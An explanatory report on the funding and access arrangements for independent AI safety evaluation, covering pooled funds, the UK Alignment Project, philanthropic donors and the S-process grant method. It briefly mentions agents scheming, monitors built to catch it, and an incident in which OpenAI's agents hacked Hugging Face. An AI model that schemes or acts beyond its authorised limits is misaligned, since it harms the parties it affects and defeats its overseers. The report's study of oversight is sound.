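# How safety funding and audit access are divided among AI developers and outside researchers

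## What is being divided, and who holds it

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. Testers examine what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies test their own models but also earn money by releasing them, so customers, governments and the public have reason to want a second opinion. Outside testers need resources to provide one, and the developers hold many of those resources.

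Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. A professor and two doctoral students want to know whether the model gives dangerous help with laboratory biology. So does a nonprofit with a few dozen staff that evaluates models full time. Both groups want an answer before the release, and they need much the same things to get it.

| What a tester needs | What it is for | Who controls it |
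|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, test design, subject experts | Donors, governments and, for some evaluators, the developers |
| Computing power | Running the model many times over | Cloud companies and developers, who sell it or give it away as API credits (free or discounted use of a model through the developer's programming interface) |
| Access to the model | Running any test at all | Before release, the developer alone; after release, anyone can use the public version on the developer's terms |
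| Information about the model | Making sense of the results | The developer |
| Time | Designing tests, repeating them, fixing mistakes | Before release, the developer, who sets the release date |
| Legal permission | Attacking safeguards without losing an account or facing a lawsuit | The developer, through its terms of service, and legislatures |
| Freedom to publish | Letting others act on the findings | The tester, unless a contract with the developer limits it |

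### The parties

Only a few dozen organizations worldwide specialize in evaluating AI models, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Most are nonprofits with a narrow specialty. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Commercial firms have begun to join them. Vals AI, a start-up, grew from eight employees to roughly thirty in 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic is paying Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, to place evaluators inside the company.

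University and independent researchers form a looser group and mostly work with what is publicly available. Philanthropic donors pay for much of the nonprofit work, sometimes through a pooled fund such as the AI Safety Fund, to which both developers and philanthropies have contributed. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry association. The AI Evaluator Forum, which a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, issued AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside testing.

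Governments also run testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release by agreement with developers, and they have had deeper access than most other testers. Institutes in poorer countries can have a smaller role. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's staff built new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

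### Two kinds of check, three kinds of access

An evaluator tests a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards, while an auditor uses information the public cannot see to check a developer's claims or practices against a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make roughly this distinction in *Frontier AI Auditing* and add that an audit should cover the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

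METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is close to an audit. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR examined this claim using non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. An evaluator with good test questions and access to the model can learn some things without much help from the developer, but an auditor depends on the developer for access to documents, staff and internal records.

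Testers also distinguish levels of access by how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a view of everything, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Definitions vary slightly. Brundage and colleagues count a view of the model's written-out reasoning as gray-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sometimes includes it under black-box access.

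### How tight the developer's hold is

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that because developers hold the data, logs and models, they largely decide what testers examine, who the testers are, who pays and what becomes public. This is broadly right, though developers control some resources much more tightly than others.

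Access is tightest before a model is released. Developers give this pre-deployment access to a select few, and Brundage and colleagues report that most outside testers get only what an ordinary user gets. So the professor and the students will most likely have to wait and test the commercial product, when the public already has access to any dangerous ability they find. Charnock and colleagues explain that this is a poorer test because the safeguards around a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics.

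Specialized evaluators have a better chance of getting access, but perhaps only for days. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the company's Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received four days, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

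A tester with access to the model still needs to know what data it learned from, what the developer's own tests found and which safeguards are switched on. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or even basic documentation of how developers had trained and deployed a model. This has since changed for a handful of organizations. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement that these assessors receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

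Even here, OpenAI sets the limits on access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

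Academic researchers may be freer to publish than specialized evaluators, who work under contract with developers. A group with no contract can publish without anyone's approval, although researchers who break a developer's terms of service during a test may fear losing their accounts or being sued. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. It also cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports in early October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

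Developers have less control over money than over the other resources. METR relies mainly on private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even the lightest kind of audit they describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a large sum for a small academic research group.

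A company can stop issuing free computing credits whenever it likes, but a donor cannot easily take back a grant it has paid out. For this reason Adan and colleagues, who studied who controls the means of evaluation, count philanthropic grants as belonging to the evaluator for the funded period and providers' credits as only partly the evaluator's. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, along with its free use of AI companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." Some researchers would welcome free credits even on these terms. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme finding that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

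Charnock and colleagues list several reasons, besides fear of bad results, why developers hold on to all this. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words can work out facts about its size and design. An evaluator given a version of the model without its refusals could misuse it. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and the developer's staff have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms can probably deal with most of these problems, as they do in other industries. They concede that some technical tools for opening a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

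### A few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the nonprofits and government institutes specializing in safety evaluation of frontier AI employed only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, gives a rough count for the developers' side. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches public sources such as LinkedIn profiles, estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had more than 11,000 employees. If "a few hundred" outside researchers means 300, the employees outnumber them by more than thirty-five to one. That ratio somewhat overstates the developers' side, because 11,000 is their whole payroll and most of those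 people do not test models for danger. Glass.ai identified 373 who worked full time on safety, which would make the insiders and outsiders about equal in number. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the safety figure too low and declined to give another. Safety researchers inside the companies also have more time, since they do not have to fit a year's questions into four business days.

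Both estimates date from before September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. METR had already announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The leading developers have raised tens of billions, as CNBC points out. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. So more grant money would not by itself produce more testing, at least not quickly.

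The shortage of people also affects independence. People who know how to test a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, as Barnes did at OpenAI and DeepMind. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who came from the nuclear field, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met.

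### Whether a check can be independent on these terms

Whether a check can be independent when the party under scrutiny, or someone close to it, supplies the means depends largely on what independence requires. Adan and colleagues say evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and report their findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and keep going over time. Both groups that wanted to test the new model fall short of this standard. The professor can say anything but cannot run the test before release, while the specialized evaluator can run it this time but has no assurance of being able to test the next one.

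Adan and colleagues applied their scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the resources for running them, were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definition, because a project that relies on someone else's computers will score low on its ability to continue without them. The result does not show whether dependent evaluators reach more lenient conclusions.

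METR's record on that narrower point is mixed. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, yet it told the public that Anthropic's risk report did not support its own conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of capture. In November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the report's conclusions, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That may well be the real reason, but outside readers still cannot judge how strong the evidence is. In this instance, METR's dependence seems to have limited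 what evidence the public could see more than it limited METR's freedom to reach a conclusion.

When Anthropic announced in September that it would fund Accenture's work directly, it cited urgency and wrote that in the long term, funding for evaluation "should come from pooled or government sources." A pooled fund could pay evaluators' salaries instead of the developer, but the developer would still control the models, the information about them and the release dates.

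## Shared safety funds: who pays in and who controls them

In October 2023, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four donors created the AI Safety Fund, which pools contributors' money and awards it through a single selection process. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Together, the companies and donors committed more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum gave only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies. It also counted the fund toward a promise its members had made at the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems.

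### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the program and handed out the companies' money, with support from an advisory committee. The committee was to include independent experts, people with experience of grantmaking and experts from AI companies, so company staff could advise on a program for testing their own employers' products.

Meridian began in April 2024 by inviting researchers to work on new ways of testing models, including red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Everyone else could register their interest through a form and wait for an open call. Inviting researchers is quick, and in a field with a few dozen specialized organizations a funder can know most of them, but it does little to help capable groups the funder doesn't know.

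The fund would also pay only for research on deployed models, meaning versions already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The professor who wanted to test a model before its release could not have used a grant for that. The Forum gave no reason for the rule, but an obvious one is that Meridian had no models to offer, and researchers can't use a grant to study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. But four of the fund's eight backers were developers with unreleased models, and they could have offered access along with the money.

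The second round was an open competition. In late 2024 the fund issued calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the calls closed in January 2025. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million in total. At most 11% of the proposals succeeded, and the average grant was a little over $450,000, about the middle of the cost range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single audit of the lightest kind.

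Four of the 11 recipients are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Toronto and Illinois. The others are nonprofits and companies, and three of these (Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty) also have direct arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic to test models. Judging by their titles, most of the projects build tests and tools. Morgan State is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Apollo is building monitors that use only black-box access to detect an agent scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The fund was paying for methods that any evaluator could use, which is worthwhile. But no title mentions a particular company or its safety claims, so nobody seems to have received a grant to check whether a given developer had told the truth.

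Meridian had closed by the time the Forum announced these grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* records that Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum began managing the fund directly. The companies' own industry association now held the money, without the outside body that had originally stood between the companies and the researchers.

The calls had closed five months before Meridian's announcement, and Meridian may have done much of the selection, so company staff did not necessarily choose the recipients. The recipients also don't seem to have been limited to groups friendly to the developers, since Apollo specializes in catching models in deception. But a researcher who wants to do work that would embarrass a member company must now ask that company's association for the money, and can no longer count on an outsider to make the decision.

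If the contributors paid in about $10 million, less than $5 million can remain for applicants, because the first round was paid from the same money. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks," which suggests that it intends to use up the fund rather than renew it.

### A government fund with company money in it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the selection for its own fund, the Alignment Project, and lets companies contribute. It launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and investors, and Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

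The money is for alignment research, the study of how to build AI that does what people intend. This work overlaps only partly with checking what developers have built. For example, economists at Yale and MIT received a grant to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the training of models more predictable. Both projects may be valuable, but the public would learn little from either about a model due for release in three weeks.

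Grants were harder to win than those from the AI Safety Fund. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, though about 60% of those shortlisted did. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total averages £450,000 (about $600,000) per project.

The Alignment Project's selection process has more stages than either Meridian or the Forum has described for its own. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), staff members called research sponsors judge the short first applications, then spend about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans. The sponsors do not sit on the panel that assesses the full proposals, because they might favor the ones they had worked on. A selection board makes the final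 decision. The terms suit established institutions. Payment normally comes monthly in arrears, and a doctoral student cannot lead a project without an employment contract, so students without one would have to apply through their professor.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and enough for about 12 average projects. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows more of the already vetted projects to go ahead. This is believable for the first round, because by the time OpenAI announced its gift, the Institute had long since chosen the topics and experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI was not among the backers at the launch. Applications closed in September 2025, and the government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, scheduled the decisions for November.

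Anthropic, however, was a backer from the start. The Institute also warned applicants that "certain funders", which it did not name, might add their own scoring methods. The warning may be mainly about investors interested in commercial applicants, for whom the Institute mentions extra checks elsewhere. Still, some of the money could come with a second test that the Institute did not design.

OpenAI has promised not to interfere with the Alignment Project, and it has also explained why it contributes. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. In its own announcement, OpenAI added that companies like itself are best placed to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can contribute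 conceptual and exploratory work. This division of labor fairly reflects who has which resources, but it leaves the companies with the models and computing power that outside evaluators need. The Alignment Project can reduce this problem a little by offering some researchers cloud computing and API credits.

UK AISI lists the affiliations of the seven expert advisers who guide the Project's direction and research focus. Andrea Lincoln, Marcelo Mattar and Shafi Goldwasser are academics. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. Sydney Levine, whom UK AISI marked as still to be confirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The other two advisers, Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, have other roles that need explaining.

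The Institute describes Kolter as a professor and department head at Carnegie Mellon University. He also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as the OpenAI Foundation confirmed in September 2026. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a system it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is not on the board of the business, but Fortune reported that he can attend all of that board's meetings. He also co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI, according to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*.

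Kolter's job at OpenAI is to block dangerous releases, so he is probably the least worrying kind of insider for a safety fund to consult. The bigger problem is that applicants can't tell from the list of advisers that he helps govern OpenAI, which supplies a fifth of the fund's money.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants, for an AI system meant to be safe by design. The Institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and its description of the process gives the advisers no part in scoring. But the advisers help choose the Project's topics, and a researcher whose own program fits those topics has an advantage before scoring begins.

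The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Institute's parent department, has published a model agreement for the grants it funds itself, and warns that other funders may use different terms. Under this agreement, researchers own what they produce and can use the grant to pay for publishing it, but not for lobbying. DSIT can change the project or the amount on reasonable notice, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. Unspent money goes back to DSIT unless it agrees otherwise. A critic of the government might find some of these terms uncomfortable, but they give AI companies no say over the results.

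When the Institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expected to offer other academic grants. There is no sign that a backer caused the change. The change is still awkward for researchers, because the Institute recommended projects of only four to six months and there is now no second round to follow them.

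### The multi-agent fund

In June 2026 Google DeepMind joined another pooled fund, worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists its partners as Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, with support from Google.org. The fund is for research on what could go wrong when large numbers of AI agents with different owners interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, most multi-agent systems today consist of agents working for a single owner, but this is beginning to change.

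Researchers could apply by August 9 for grants of up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The $10 million fund would cover 33 grants of $300,000 or ten of $1 million.

Google DeepMind had some influence on the choice of subject. Its paper "Distributional AGI Safety" was the first of three recent papers that inspired the call, according to the text in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026). Paying outsiders to follow up a good paper is not improper, but a developer that helps choose the question can steer outside research without seeing any applications. Questions about agents in general are also less awkward for any one company than questions about its latest model.

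| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the topics | The Forum's members and their partners chose the original focus; the Forum decides how to use what is left | UK AISI, with guidance from seven advisers | The funding partners, drawing on three papers, one of them from Google DeepMind |
| Reviews proposals | Meridian with its advisory committee at first; the Forum has managed the fund since 2025 and has not named the reviewers | UK AISI staff, then a separate panel; a selection board decides | Not known |
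| Signs the grants | Meridian as administrator, then the Forum | The UK department for its own grants; other backers may use separate agreements | Not known |
| Keeps unspent money | The Forum controls the remainder of the fund; the rule for individual grants is not known | The UK department, for its own grants | Not known |

Developers pay into all three funds, and there is no evidence that any developer has blocked a proposal. The funds are also too small for a developer to use them to deprive its critics of money. One philanthropy spends far more than all three combined.

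### The larger donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, roughly 35 times what the AI Safety Fund started with. Only part of this money pays for checks on developers, because it also covers security, technical research and bringing new people into the field.

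Redwood Research is an example of such a check. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the incident. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two further years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and publishes its data.

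Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, worth $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base amount and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, and Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other researchers. Pirate Wires (2026) dates the announcement to July, barely a month after Resolution was founded.

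Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. The AI Safety Fund announced its second round, worth about a thirtieth as much, 11 months after the calls closed. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Its staff also encourage organizations to ask for more money and help found new ones. A group that Coefficient believes in can therefore grow very quickly, without a competition or a selection board. Few other funders offer similar amounts to the groups it turns down, and it expects to keep refusing many good proposals. It says staff time limits it more than money does.

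Some organizations rely on several funders. FAR.AI, one of the 11 recipients in the AI Safety Fund's second round, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An average AI Safety Fund grant would be about 1.5% of that. The developers could withdraw such a grant without doing FAR.AI much harm, though losing Coefficient's support would presumably be more serious.

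The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than Coefficient. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. One of the Foundation's main areas is "AI resilience," which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says overlaps with Coefficient's work. The Foundation is both a donor and OpenAI's controlling owner, since Kolter's committee is part of the Foundation's board.

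In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to that board and committee. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation said he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters at the Center and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it also means the government can no longer use one of its best-qualified people to judge evaluations.

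Anthropic is setting up something similar with 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation it reached when it listed on the stock market in November. Its Public Benefit Fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research in-house and use the new fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers displaced by AI. So the fund does not clearly meet Anthropic's own call for evaluators to have pooled or government money.

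### Scrutiny and share prices

Berger told Semafor in September that new wealth from AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based the figure on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. Berger compared the total to the spending of four or five Gates Foundations. That total covers all causes, including malaria and animal welfare, and AI safety's share is unknown. Even 1% would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to the field in 2025.

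Much of this money may arrive late or never. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Kumar Garg, whose organization Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

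Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes from Berger's figure that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. If Stan is right, outside evaluators will have plenty of money while AI companies' valuations are high and will run short when those valuations fall.

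This is mostly wrong about the money donors have spent so far. Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. His personal fortune and the couple's foundation then totaled around $21 billion, so Anthropic accounted for a little over 2% on that estimate. The stake is probably worth several times as much now. Meta, Facebook's parent, also builds AI models, so any of the fortune still in Meta shares depends on the industry to some degree too. But Coefficient did not need a boom in Anthropic's shares to fund Redwood.

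Stan's argument is stronger about the future, but AI valuations are already pushing up safety budgets before most of the AI money has arrived. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster mainly because powerful AI may come sooner than it had thought, and because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organizations to be large enough to use them well. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cut the OpenAI Foundation's assets by about $13 billion, roughly 13 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

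A fall in share values would not affect evaluators immediately. Redwood's new funding covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three, and a foundation can keep spending steadily while its assets shrink. In the Associated Press story that WFTV republished, Cameron Meyer Shorb, executive director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, said that effective altruists, who have long supported AI safety, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Their hard lesson was Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer who went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. Having several donors reduces the risk less if they all hold shares in the same two companies. A crash could also lead developers short of cash to rush out products and cut their own testing just as outside safety funding fell.

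Donors' willingness to pay for criticism is separate from how much they have to give. The main reply to Stan's worry is that a donor at arm's length can fund critics of the company that made the donor rich. Coefficient's record with OpenAI supports this. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million. In explaining the grant, it mentioned informal relationships between the two staffs and a wish to become closely involved with such organizations. Years later it was paying the salaries of people who investigated OpenAI's runaway agents.

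Berger argues that philanthropy suits this role because government moves slowly and "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves." He rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation," although Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic's executives. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." The couple will not profit personally, but their charitable work still has an interest in Anthropic's success, because a higher share price means more to give away.

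Coefficient can fund criticism of OpenAI more easily than criticism of Anthropic, because it has no stake in OpenAI. Donors have already paid for some criticism of Anthropic: METR, which is funded mainly by private philanthropy, publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report. But METR did this before the listing made Anthropic's staff some of the richest prospective donors in the field.

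Donors also vary in how closely they are tied to the companies. Hundreds of employees who each choose their own causes would find it hard to punish a critic together. A founder who has promised tens of billions of dollars in shares has more to lose from a damaging report, and a fund that Anthropic owns outright is hardly independent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation has conflicting incentives. Fortune reported that OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety will come before financial considerations, so the Foundation has good reason to want to learn about safety problems early. But the research it funds could also reveal problems that shrink its own endowment. From spring 2027, when more of Anthropic's employees can give their shares away, it should become clearer whether evaluators funded by AI wealth are willing to publish findings that might lower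 its value.

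## Methods for dividing a budget among applicants

A donor with $1 million and several million dollars' worth of requests needs a way to choose among them. A famous evaluator with a good proposal will probably get money under any method. The choice of method matters more to applicants the experts disagree about and to those the experts have never heard of.

### Panel scoring

Most public research funders use panels. Several reviewers read each proposal and rate it against set criteria. The funder averages their ratings, sometimes after a meeting at which reviewers can change their minds, and ranks the proposals. It then funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The score of the last proposal funded is the cut-off.

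When a funder ranks proposals by average score and pays the top ones in full, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a group receives its full request or nothing. *Funding decision making systems* discusses an alternative in which the funder pays a percentage of each request, with higher percentages for higher ratings. Averaging scores also favors proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal that gets 7 out of 10 from all five reviewers will beat one that gets three 10s and two 1s.

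### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, uses a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund looks for applicants with strong support from one person instead of mild support from everyone. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of that was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

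The fund invites a group of people, called recommenders, to judge the applications. Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal value function, which states how much the next dollar would be worth to an applicant that has already received x dollars. The value normally falls as x rises, because an organization spends first on what it needs most. In the simplest version, the recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, v₀, and the amount L at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and joins the two with a straight line:

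v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/L)

The commentator Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes a more flexible version that lets recommenders join several lines together. A recommender can then put a high value on an applicant's first $100,000 and almost none on the rest. Zvi, who was a recommender that year, sets out roughly these steps:

1. Organizations apply. People called speculators, who have budgets of their own, can give any applicant money right away. Applicants that get at least $10,000 this way enter the main round.
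2. Recommenders read the applications, investigate some of them and write their value functions.
3. They meet several times to argue and revise the functions.
4. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender will direct.
5. Software goes through the recommenders in turn. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's list, counting what everyone has given so far.
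6. The turns continue until the money runs out. The fund then subtracts any speculation grants it has already paid.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $500,000 each. The applicants are a program that trains new evaluators and the two groups that wanted to test a new model: the specialized nonprofit and the professor with two students. Ben thinks the professor's small group can use only a limited amount of money, so the value he assigns it falls by four points with every $100,000. All the other values fall by one point per $100,000.

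| Applicant | Request | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Average | Grant under panel scoring | Grant under the S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $600,000 | 10 | 2 | 6 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Training program | $400,000 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Professor | $200,000 | 1 | 9 | 5 | $0 | $200,000 |

Ana starts with the nonprofit and Ben with the professor. Once the professor has $125,000, Ben values another dollar there at 4, the same as the first dollar for the training program. He then gives the program four dollars for every dollar he gives the professor, which keeps the two values equal. Ana would have started funding the program after giving the nonprofit $300,000, but Ben's money has made the program's next dollar less valuable to her, so she gives all her money to the nonprofit.

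A panel that averaged the same first-dollar values would rank the professor last. The nonprofit and the training program would use up the whole $1 million, and Ben's 9 would not affect how the money was divided.

Grants also depend on how much money the funder trusts each recommender to direct. If Ana had $800,000 to direct and Ben had $200,000, the professor would get only $140,000. In SFF's 2025 round, three recommenders on a track meant to emphasize freedom directed $13.99 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The three on the fairness track directed $1.8 million, less than expected. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, so the S-process is more advisory than binding.

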